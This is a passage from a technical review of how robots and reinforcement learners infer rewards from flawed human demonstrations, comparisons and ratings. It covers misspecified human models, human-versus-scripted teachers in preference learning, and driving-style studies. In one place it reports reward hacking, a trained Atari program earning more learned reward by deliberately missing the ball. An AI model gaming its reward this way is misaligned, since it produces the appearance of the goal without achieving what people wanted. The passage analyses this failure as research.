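Even with a better β, the robot still uses a simplified model of people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that any realistic model of human behavior will always contain some error, and examines whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward.

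In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They measure the error in a model of a person by the model's *KL divergence* from the person's behavior, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as its probabilities get further from the right ones.

The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing exactly how far to move a cup. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any error limit above zero, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that limit of the model's predictions in every situation, but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared error possible.

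An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. Someone can put a cup down at any distance between 0 and 1 from a laptop, and wants it close to the laptop. They behave exactly as the model predicts, except that they are a billion times more likely than predicted to put the cup in a strip 10⁻¹⁸ wide at distance 1. They do this only about once in a billion tries, so the model is almost perfect. But if that is the only demonstration the robot sees, it will infer that the person wants the cup as far away as possible.

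The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

For example, if c = 4 and the average divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.01, so a typical error is about 0.1 or less.

This limit holds only if both the real person's behavior and the robot's model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward weights. This means that a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against a weight must bend downward everywhere, by at least an amount set by c. Once an action starts to become less likely as the weight rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, if someone becomes less likely to use the path near the laptop as they care more about the laptop, caring even more can't make them more likely to use it. Hong and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations would identify a unique reward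 if the model were right.

The two results are compatible because the person with the strange habit violates this condition by changing behavior abruptly at one value of the weight. The discouraging proof also uses a specially chosen set of demonstrations that the person would hardly ever give, whereas the limit applies to the average over the demonstrations that the person normally gives.

People without strange habits can violate the condition too. In Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid world, moving up from the center is the best action when the weight is low or high, but not when it is in between.

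The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence for a short-sighted person, based on the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose there are four possible actions and rewards of at most 1, and the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the person's is 0.9. The formula then guarantees only that the divergence is below 720, which rules out almost nothing. Researchers need experiments to find out how large the errors usually are.

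### Recordings from ten people

Hong and colleagues collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. Some or all of the players were colleagues from Berkeley's AI research groups. The unknown reward was a single number, the horizontal position of the pad.

The researchers combined all the recordings, trained a program to imitate them, and used it as the "true" human in the experiment. Like the people, the program tended to compensate too little for gravity and often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways.

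The robot's model of the human started as a nearly perfect player. Hong and colleagues then improved the model in steps, making it act like the imitation program more often at each step. As the model came closer to the human behavior, the error in the inferred pad position fell. The researchers found no sign that a small modeling error could cause a large reward error.

This was a favorable way to improve a model, because each step mixed in more of the exact behavior the model was supposed to predict. Researchers usually don't have that behavior, so they add an assumption, such as that people are short-sighted, which may make the model better in one respect and worse in another. For example, Milli and Dragan's mixture of literal and teaching behavior predicted people's demonstrations better but didn't infer their rewards any better. Inferring one number from the combined behavior of ten people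 is also much easier than inferring several weights for each person.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They derive the exact conditions under which a wrong model keeps the reward error below a chosen limit, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They seek a guarantee, which has to cover unusual cases, whereas the Lunar Lander experiment tested one fairly ordinary case.

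The optimistic reading is more plausible for everyday robot tasks, and it gives researchers a good reason to keep improving their models of people. But it depends on a condition that nobody has verified for people teaching a robot arm, so it isn't enough where a rare mistake would be dangerous. Both readings also focus on small errors in the model. A robot that assumes β = 10 for someone who keeps slipping has a large error in its model, and the worked example shows that this error alone can reverse the robot's conclusion.

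### Players who expected a slower game

Some mistakes are sensible actions based on wrong beliefs. For example, a Lunar Lander player who thinks the spacecraft falls more slowly than it does may fire the engine too late and crash. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried to infer such beliefs from the recorded play of 12 people, whose average age was 24.

The researchers knew where each player was supposed to land, so they took the reward as given and looked for the game physics that made the player's actions most sensible. They considered 100 random versions of the game, which differed in seven settings such as engine power and game speed. The players' actions made the most sense in a game that ran more slowly than the real one.

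Reddy and colleagues then used this estimate to help people play. Whenever a player pressed a key, the assistant worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

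These results show that the estimate was useful, but they don't show that players held those beliefs. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also seem to expect a slower game. That player would benefit from the assistant too, since the spacecraft moved 30 percent more slowly with its help. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less mental effort.

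The user study also did not involve inferring what anyone wanted. To a robot that doesn't know the goal, a player who lands a spacecraft short of the pad may have misjudged the physics or may have wanted to land there. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that not knowing the rewards usually makes a person's actual beliefs too difficult to learn. A single known task may not be enough either, because any action would make sense if the player believed that every key led straight to the pad. The researchers therefore used nine landing sites.

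The researchers tested reward inference only on a simulated person, who moved around a seven-by-seven grid using keys that didn't do what the person thought they did. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which assumed the person's beliefs about the keys were correct, inferred the wrong rewards. When the researchers first learned those beliefs from tasks with known rewards, the same method could infer new rewards accurately. Another method that learned beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

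A robot may therefore have to watch someone pursue known goals before it can work out unknown ones. Calibrating β also requires this. The known goals supply information that behavior alone can't provide, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. However, this two-step approach works only if the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in the new task, and beliefs about physics may change with practice. Ghosal and colleagues tested the approach on people for β, but Reddy and colleagues did not test it on people for beliefs.

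### Richer models and the data behind them

Researchers keep developing more detailed models of people's mistakes, but have rarely tested whether these recover a real person's reward. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who plan well but forget what they have seen, like someone who looks for their phone in several wrong places. Its method can estimate how forgetful someone is from fewer than 100 steps, but was tested only on simulated people.

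Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β when they train a language model on preferences. Another language model estimates the probability D that a preference comes from a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(θ − D)])

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The method reduced bias in the trained model. But Horter and colleagues created the biased preferences themselves, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real annotators' mistakes.

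In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) give each demonstrator a separate β and a separate error in the reward, so their method can represent someone who consistently pursues slightly the wrong thing. They trained programs to play two Atari games using recordings of skilled human players, an expert program's play, or both.

| Average game score | Expert program only | Human players only | Both |
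|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, standard method | 754 | 179 | 755 |
| Space Invaders, with demonstrator errors | 768 | 123 | 910 |
| Qbert, standard method | 8,092 | 809 | 8,182 |
| Qbert, with demonstrator errors | 8,049 | 1,087 | 9,336 |

The new method made better use of the combined data, but a higher game score doesn't show that it inferred what the players wanted. The human recordings also differed in color and sampling rate from the game used for testing, which is why training on them alone worked so badly. The method may have helped by correcting for these technical differences rather than for human error. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards only in a simulated grid world.

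Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, studied a task closer to teaching a household robot. They used recordings of six people who had marked preferred roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot through it. From one trip per person, the researchers estimated the person's skill and how much weight they gave to a short path, the restricted areas and the roads. With simulated demonstrators, their better method reached an average alignment score of 0.90. The true weights for the six real people were unknown, so the researchers checked the estimates against how often each person had broken their own rules.

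One of the six people entered restricted areas six times and drove the wrong way on the roads 36 times. The method estimated that this person was among the least skilled, which could explain both kinds of mistake. But it also inferred that the person put zero weight on avoiding the restricted areas, even though the person had marked them as off limits.

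## Simulated and human teachers compared in the same learning system

Researchers can measure how much people's mistakes harm a robot's learning by training it twice, once with a simulated teacher and once with a person, while keeping the task, the algorithm and the amount of teaching the same. Any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must then come from the teacher. Papers that report both simulations and a user study come close to this design but often change something else too. *CRED*, for example, used the same measure of success for simulated and real people, but limited the user study to three methods to avoid tiring participants.

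Most of these comparisons score both the robot taught by a person and the robot taught by the simulated teacher on the rule that the simulated teacher follows. A person who values something else then looks like a worse teacher, even if the robot has learned exactly what that person wanted, as can happen whenever researchers assign the objective. Researchers can narrow the gap in scores by telling people to follow the rule, but then they are measuring how reliably people apply it.

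People can also teach a robot better than the simulated teacher does, even when success is measured by the simulated teacher's rule. If that rule gives points only for reaching a goal, the robot learns nothing until it gets there, whereas a person may reward it for getting closer, which researchers call *reward shaping*.

### Demonstrations by people and by programs

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared human demonstrations with demonstrations by a trained program. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called the *discriminator* learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the robot's. At each moment it estimates the probability D that the behavior is the demonstrator's, and the robot receives more reward when D is high. This reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations and changes throughout training.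 It doesn't provide weights that researchers could compare with what the demonstrator wanted.

The researchers trained more than 500,000 simulated agents with different combinations of over 50 design choices. They had both kinds of demonstration for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered hand. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of performance across random settings of everything else, which is roughly what a developer could expect after trying 13 settings. The best options depended on who had given the demonstrations:

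| Design choice | Program's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D) was best | −ln(1 − D) was best |
| What the discriminator sees | Usually better with actions as well as states | Better with states only |
| Size of the discriminator | Mattered little unless it was very small | Smaller was better |
| Protection against overfitting | Helped less | Helped more |

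Orsini and colleagues present the sizes of these differences in charts and emphasize the changes in rank. The change in the best reward formula is the easiest to explain:

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 |

Both formulas reward convincing behavior about equally. But the one that worked best with the program's demonstrations has no lower limit, so it heavily penalizes anything the demonstrator would clearly never do. People pause to think before they act, and a robot that can't match their timing may incur this penalty repeatedly. The formula that worked best with human demonstrations never goes below zero, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps when the robot can't match people exactly.

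Some of the mismatch came from how the human demonstrations were recorded. People could end a demonstration when they thought the task was done, but the robot always had to continue for 200 steps. This may be why ignoring people's actions helped, since the robot had to make similar movements at a different speed. Some people also stopped before the door was fully open, which is the position that scores highest, and some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed.

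The study therefore compares recordings that differ in more than the kind of teacher, and the researchers acknowledge that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. Its results still give developers a good reason not to choose a method using only a program's demonstrations. If every method scored lower by the same amount with people, the choice would stay the same, but when the ranking changes, developers who rely on the simulation choose the wrong method.

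### Human and scripted answers to the same questions

Preference queries allow a cleaner comparison because people and a scripted teacher can answer in the same format. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare video clips one to two seconds long. A neural network learned a reward from their answers while a simulated robot practiced. In other runs, a scripted teacher answered instead, always choosing the clip with the higher score.

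Across eight simulated robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. Random mistakes alone could explain a gap of this size. If someone answers a question with two options wrongly 10 percent of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so the robot needs nearly twice as many answers. With 5 percent wrong answers, it needs about 1.4 times as many.

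The researchers collected 5,500 human answers for each of seven Atari video games. Training on these usually worked as well as training on the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40 percent fewer scripted answers. On Q\*bert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

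People did better than the scripted teacher in two cases. In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, so some of the credit belongs to the researchers. The score included a similar bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, a program rarely passes other cars by chance early in training, but people rewarded any progress toward passing them. The resulting program outperformed one that the researchers had trained with the same algorithm on the actual score.

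Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs for each scripted condition but had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robotics tasks. They also removed a penalty for joint torque from the robotics scores because people can't see torque in a video. This made the scripted teacher's goal more like the one people could judge, so the gap might be larger with an unmodified score.

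### Mistakes and different goals

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) investigated why human answers sometimes work worse than simulated ones. With either kind of teacher, the learned reward may fit the answers poorly, or the program may fail to maximize it. Human teachers may also choose the wrong clip by mistake, or want something other than a high score.

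The researchers trained programs on nine Atari games, using an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Either people or a script answered the comparisons. In most games, human and scripted answers led to similar results. Human answers led to better play only in Beamrider, and to clearly worse play in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

To estimate the effect of mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the scripted teacher's answers. The human teachers had made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze full of traps.

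Unlike the scripted teacher, people in Breakout and Pong cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Suppose one clip of Pong shows a player missing the ball, losing a point, and then making an easy hit after the restart. Another shows the ball traveling toward the opponent, with no hit and no change in the score. The scripted teacher prefers the second clip, but a person looking for hits may prefer the first. The researchers found that the trained program sometimes scored higher on the reward learned from people if it missed the ball on purpose.

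People also taught a different goal in Montezuma's Revenge. They punished the player's deaths, which don't reduce the score, and the program became passive as a result. The annotator's preference for clips that seemed to explore in a particular direction trapped the program in repetitive behavior, although the researchers had expected human guidance to help most in games that require exploration.

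These people probably didn't want a player who drops the ball. They rewarded what looked like good play in a 1.7-second clip, and the program learned to produce that look without playing well. The low score therefore reflects a real failure to convey the goal, which a simulation with random errors would not have predicted.

Ibarz and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards against the true score. This comparison favored the scripted teacher, because they chose its most successful run, which used extra answers generated from the demonstrations, but had only one human run to plot. The game performance results don't involve these extra answers, but they also include only one human run for each amount of feedback.

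### Crowd workers against a script

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale with about 100 crowd workers who had no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers read the judging criteria and saw five examples with explanations. The researchers then discarded work that agreed too rarely with a small set of expert answers. With these steps, agreement with the experts reached 98 percent on a driving task. The filtering removes careless answers, but it would also remove those of a careful worker who wanted something different.

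Yuan and colleagues used three learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) that learned from fixed recordings of behavior instead of practicing the task. For the reward, they used two kinds of neural network, a transformer that uses the history of a clip and a simple network that scores each moment separately. The table shows average performance on nine locomotion datasets, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior.

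| Algorithm | Simple network, scripted | Simple network, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly affects the average with IQL. With TD3BC, people's answers look much worse than the script's when the reward comes from a simple network, but better when it comes from a transformer. The answers were the same in both cases, so the gap can't be due to the teachers alone.

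Although the averages for IQL are close, the results also vary widely between datasets. On one dataset with a hopping robot, crowd answers raised performance from 70 to 87 with the simple network but lowered it from 64 to 23 with the transformer. Each result is an average of only three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also reports that the difference between human and scripted answers depended on the method. Two of its three methods performed about equally well with both, but the third, which combined a transformer reward model with CQL, performed much worse with scripted answers.

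On all five Atari games tested, crowd answers led to higher average scores than scripted ones, but in three of them the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. The difference was clear in Breakout, where the average was 34 with crowd answers and 3 with scripted ones, and in Q\*bert, where it was about 11,300 and 8,200. Human teachers had done poorly on Breakout in one of the earlier studies and on Q\*bert in the other, so the game alone doesn't determine which teacher is better. The new study filtered its answers and trained on existing recordings, either of which might explain the reversal. A program that learns from recordings also has less opportunity to discover that it can earn reward by dropping the ball.

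The driving results are the best evidence that people can know something the scripted teacher's rule omits. For driving, Yuan and colleagues measured how often the car completed its maneuver, not how much reward it earned under that rule, which combined eight factors the researchers had carefully chosen.

| Driving task | Trained directly on the rule | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
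| Cruising | 71 percent | 55 percent | 62 percent |
| Left turn | 53 percent | 52 percent | 70 percent |
| Another car cutting in | 85 percent | 81 percent | 80 percent |

On the left turn, crowd answers did much better than the hand-written rule, so the problem was probably in the rule. The researchers describe the cars trained on human answers as more cautious and more likely to follow traffic rules. If they had scored the cars by the hand-written rule alone, they might have counted that caution as human error.

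A script can also miss things that are obvious to a person watching. In *Preference Transformer*, people recognized that a four-legged robot in a maze was heading the right way, but the scripted teacher did not. This advantage doesn't always lead to better behavior. On the maze tasks in Yuan and colleagues' study, the transformer reward scored slightly lower with crowd answers than with scripted ones under IQL (56 and 58), but higher under CQL (50 and 46).

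### Ratings from eight people

People can also rate one clip at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, which takes one clip from each rating level and ranks the clips by their predicted reward. It then compares these ranks with the person's ratings. Suppose someone rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, but their ranks by predicted reward are 0, 2 and 1. The error is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Training changes the reward to reduce this error.

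The rival method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), assigns each rating a fixed range of total reward and pulls all clips with the same rating toward the same values. R4 needs only the order of the ratings. The researchers prove that when ratings are noisy, R4 fits the average rating each clip would receive, so random mistakes reverse the order of two clips only if they give the worse clip a higher average rating.

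Of the eight participants, seven rated clips of Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The researchers told them what good behavior looked like, including slow, controlled movement in Reacher, and used 100 ratings per person and task for training. Participants chose their own number of rating levels and used between 4 and 12. Some gave a particular rating to only one clip.

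| Final reward by the task's own score, higher is better | R4 | RbRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.0055 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. For Hopper, the reported test statistics are consistent with a comparison across the six participants. The standard deviation there was 17 percent of the average for R4 and 50 percent for RbRL, so R4's results depended less on who gave the ratings. For Reacher, the statistics are consistent with five values per method, although seven people rated that task. The researchers trained five rewards for each person, so the Reacher standard deviations may reflect differences between training runs instead of between people.

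The direct comparison of teachers covered only Reacher, where simulated ratings gave slightly better results than human ones. The researchers attribute this to noise in people's ratings. People tend to rate clips with similar scores differently, which the simulated teacher mostly avoids because it assigns each clip to a level based on its score. Some of these differences may be mistakes, but the instructions also left people to decide how to weigh slow movement against staying near the target.

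The paper's simulations with fixed recordings used equal numbers of clips at each rating level, while people's ratings were uneven. If the comparison used those balanced data, some of the small gap may also come from the selection of clips rather than the quality of the ratings.

R4 beat RbRL on Reacher with both simulated and human ratings, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the right method. This is more reassuring than the results with human demonstrations, but it comes from one task and two methods. The participants were also well prepared, since seven of the eight had expertise in computing and everyone could practice first. They could also skip any clip they were unsure about.

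### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Extra answers can make up for random mistakes. In Pong, Ibarz and colleagues needed very little scripted feedback to train a good player, but the player trained with human feedback improved significantly as they collected more of it. Comparing the teachers after the same small number of answers can therefore make people look worse than they would after another hour of teaching.

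How much a mistake matters also depends on the learning method. *Residual Reward Models* tested this by having a scripted teacher give wrong answers while a simulated robot learned to press a button:

| Method | Success with 10 percent wrong answers | Success with 15 percent wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 16 percent | 2 percent |
| Same method with a hand-written first guess at the reward | 99 percent | 46 percent |

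An error rate of 10 percent is within the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed in people, so the same person might seem a very poor teacher with one method and an almost perfect one with the other. The first guess helps because the robot starts with roughly the right behavior and uses the answers only to correct it. The researchers also trained a robot to open a window with 400 answers from five volunteers, and their method again beat a standard one. But they didn't run a scripted teacher on the same task, so the experiment doesn't compare human and scripted teachers.

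*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people on seven datasets. Two datasets with a walking robot account for the entire difference. On one of them, the score was 108 with the script and 91 with people. On the other five datasets, the average was 75.2 with the script and 75.6 with people. Four people without a robotics background answered the questions for the arm tasks, while the locomotion answers came from an earlier study, so different people taught the two kinds of task.

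The kind of feedback probably matters too, but none of these studies compared demonstrations, comparisons and ratings from both simulated and human teachers on the same tasks. The appendix of *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives one reason to expect a difference. The paper's scripted teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip, which is easy to learn from, whereas people find it easier to compare clips or call them good or bad. People also label fewer clips because their time is limited, and they make mistakes. A simulation can include these limitations by using a small number of comparisons and adding errors. If it leaves them out, a large gap between simulated and human results may reflect an unrealistically helpful script more than poor human teaching.

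Whether the scripted score matches what people value can affect which kind of teacher does better, as well as by how much. In language model training, by contrast, the synthetic answers come from another model instead of a known score. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that such answers produce good results at a small fraction of the cost of human ones but stop helping early. Human answers can eventually produce better results, although their quality varies widely between sources. In a robot simulation scored by the script's own rule, the script has the correct answer to every question, so people can outperform it only by teaching that rule in a more helpful way.

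Before recruiting anyone, developers can estimate the effect of random mistakes by adding errors to the scripted answers. But no error rate would make a scripted Pong teacher prefer hitting the ball to winning points. To find such differences in preference, researchers have to examine which clips people and the script disagree about, and ask people what they were trying to reward.

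## Studies that learn participants' own preferences

When participants decide for themselves how a robot should behave, researchers can judge the robot only by the participants' ratings and later choices. In most of these studies, though, the researchers set the goal, and participants decide only how to trade off its parts against each other.

### One demonstration, then fifteen questions

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had 15 people teach a physical Fetch robot to reach for a target near a box. They told participants to get the gripper as close to the target as possible, avoid the box and keep the gripper low. Each participant decided how to trade off keeping the gripper low against keeping it far from the box, whereas in *CRED* the researchers worded the instructions to define the true reward.

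The DemPref method begins with a demonstration. The robot starts by treating all weight vectors up to length one as equally likely, then multiplies the probability of each candidate w by exp(β w · φ(demonstration)). It asks preference queries only after this update, so it doesn't use its first questions on weights that the demonstration has already made unlikely.

Each participant taught the robot with DemPref, by giving one demonstration and answering 15 queries, and with ordinary IRL, by giving five demonstrations. They steered the arm from a keyboard in both cases. The researchers then trained the robot in simulation on each inferred reward and had the physical arm carry out three movements in a different scene from the one used for teaching.

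Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather use it again (p = 0.0201 for both), but they did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, for a total wait of more than 11 minutes, and several people complained about the delay.

Palan and colleagues chose five demonstrations and 15 queries because a simulated person taught both robots about equally well with those amounts. Real people did not teach them equally well, so the simulation probably overestimated how useful people's demonstrations were compared with their answers. The results may also differ partly because the simulation compared reward weights, while participants rated the robots' movements in a new scene.

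The study had no group that only answered questions, so it can't show whether the demonstration helped. The evidence that demonstrations help comes from simulations of three tasks, in which the robot learned as much from one demonstration and ten answers as from 20 to 35 answers alone. On the arm task, starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one, but still better than starting with none.

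### Why five demonstrations did worse

Many participants struggled with the keyboard, and the IRL robot learned only from their demonstrations. The researchers expected this to hurt the robot's performance, but they were surprised that in many cases it didn't even try to reach the target. In several of these cases, IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the box, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test scenes.

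A made-up example shows why the mistake stayed hidden during teaching. Reaching for the target brings the gripper closer to the target but also to the box. In each pair of weights, the first number is for closeness to the target and the second is for distance from the box.

| Scene | Closeness to target gained | Distance from box lost | Change in reward, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Change in reward, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
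|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| Test, with the box closer | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.28 | −0.08 |

With either pair of weights, the robot reaches for the target in the teaching scene. In the test scene, a robot with the second pair does better by staying where it is. Palan and colleagues expect better features and more varied teaching scenes to help. They suggest that queries may be less sensitive to both problems but did not test this separately.

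The update formula that Palan and colleagues print may also have contributed, because it leaves out the Boltzmann formula's sum over all the paths the person could have taken. Suppose someone passes the box at 20 centimeters when most paths would pass it at 30. Under the full formula, this is evidence that they care little about distance from the box. Under the shortened one, any positive distance is evidence that they do care, unless the features have been scaled so that an average path scores zero. If the IRL robot used the shortened formula, it would have repeated this error with each of the five demonstrations. Answers to queries don't have this problem, because each one compares two specific paths.

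### Questions people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues report the same 15-person experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence for DemPref. They also improve how the robot chooses its questions and test this on people's own preferences.

The original method looks for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical paths satisfy this criterion perfectly, although the answer would teach the robot nothing. Their replacement also considers how sure the *person* would be:

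information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty about the answer

If two paths are equally good under every set of weights, the robot and the person each have one bit of uncertainty about which path the person will choose, so the information gain is zero. If half the candidate weights strongly favor one path and half strongly favor the other, the robot still has one bit of uncertainty but the person knows the answer at once, so the gain is close to one bit.

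Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch arm. They first ranked the features by importance, which the researchers hoped would keep their answers consistent. Each person then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they could also tell the paths apart significantly more often with these questions.

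After the simulated tasks, participants saw the best path under each inferred reward and rated their agreement with a statement that path A fit their preferences better than path B. Path A was the one from information gain, and participants preferred it (p < 0.05), but people who tend to agree with statements would have favored it because of the wording. The researchers skipped this comparison with the physical arm because computing the best paths would have taken too long. The physical arm experiment therefore shows that people found the questions easier, but not that the robot learned what they wanted.

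The researchers do not report how well a reward learned from the 15 answers to one method's questions predicted the other 15, or how closely the inferred weights matched each person's ranking of the features. Neither check would have required anything more from the participants. They also used only simulated people to test their theorem that demonstrations should come before questions.

### Driving and being driven

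DemPref treats a demonstration as a flawed attempt to show what the person wants. But a person may also demonstrate a behavior skillfully and want the robot to behave differently. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this possibility with 15 students in a driving simulator.

In the first session, participants drove a 9.6-mile course with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers told them to drive as they would on real roads. They later returned as passengers. In each of four traffic situations, they experienced four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Participants didn't know that their own driving was included, and the researchers disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing jittery steering. After each ride, participants rated how much they would want that style for everyday use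 and how similar it was to their own. The researchers measured how defensive each style was from following distances, speeds and braking.

On average, people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs. In each situation, 80 to 93 percent gave the same ride their top ratings for both preference and similarity to their own driving. But 46 to 67 percent failed to identify their own driving.

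| How defensive the styles were | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Preferred style and the style people thought was their own | 0.86 |
| Style people thought was their own and their actual style | 0.40 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. But participants judged preference and similarity in the same interview, so someone who enjoyed a ride may have assumed that it resembled their own driving, which would also explain the ratings. Participants weren't entirely wrong about their own driving, since between a third and a half recognized their style. Guessing among four rides would succeed about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if people could name several.

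Six of the 15 participants never preferred another style to their own, and the preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four situations. In one of the other two, where a car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several had left more room than the defensive car did, then preferred the defensive car. Commenting on their own driving, one of them said it left more room than they would have. The main test also seems to count each person's four situations as independent data, which makes the p-value smaller than it should be.

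A simulator without motion may make fast driving feel different, and four styles are too few to find out exactly what each person wanted. However, another simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), gives the main result some support. Only some participants wanted a car that drove like them, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

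### What driving can teach about a passenger's reward

Suppose a car can follow the one ahead at three distances. When driving, a person gives saving time a weight of 0.7 and the gap a weight of 0.3. When riding as a passenger, the same person gives saving time a weight of 0.45 and the gap a weight of 0.55.

| Following distance | Time saved | Gap | Reward as a driver | Reward as a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
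| Short | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The robot initially assigns equal probability to both sets of weights, and β is 10. After watching the person follow at a short distance three times, it assigns a probability of 99.5 percent to the driver's weights. This inference is correct about how the person drives and will predict their fourth drive well, but as a passenger they will still want a bigger gap.

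More driving data only increases the robot's confidence in weights that are wrong for a passenger. Testing the reward on held-out drives would not reveal the problem, because those drives reflect the same driver's weights. Researchers would have to test it on choices people make as passengers. Queries can provide such choices, but only if the person experiences both rides. People who compare animations of a car, as in Bıyık and colleagues' driving task, are spectators, and their preferences may differ from those they have as drivers or passengers.

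Making every car a little more defensive than its owner wouldn't work either, since some of Basu and colleagues' participants wanted the car to drive more aggressively than they did after a car ahead slowed down. *MAVERIC* (2023) proposes a system that can make a car drive more or less aggressively than its user does. The user's demonstrations are then still useful as a starting point, but someone has to find out how far the car should depart from them, and in which situations.

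The result is weaker evidence about robot arms. Basu and colleagues asked people to drive normally, not to show how they would like to be driven. They suspect that people might be unable to demonstrate the style they want, but nobody in the study tried to. A person guiding an arm around a laptop usually knows they are teaching the robot, so their demonstration should be closer to what they want, at least if they can control the arm.

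### Teaching in one scene and testing in another

In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023), 14 people chose their own preferences, unlike participants in the earlier studies of corrections. They taught a Franka arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle, and the researchers checked whether the robot could apply those preferences in new scenes.

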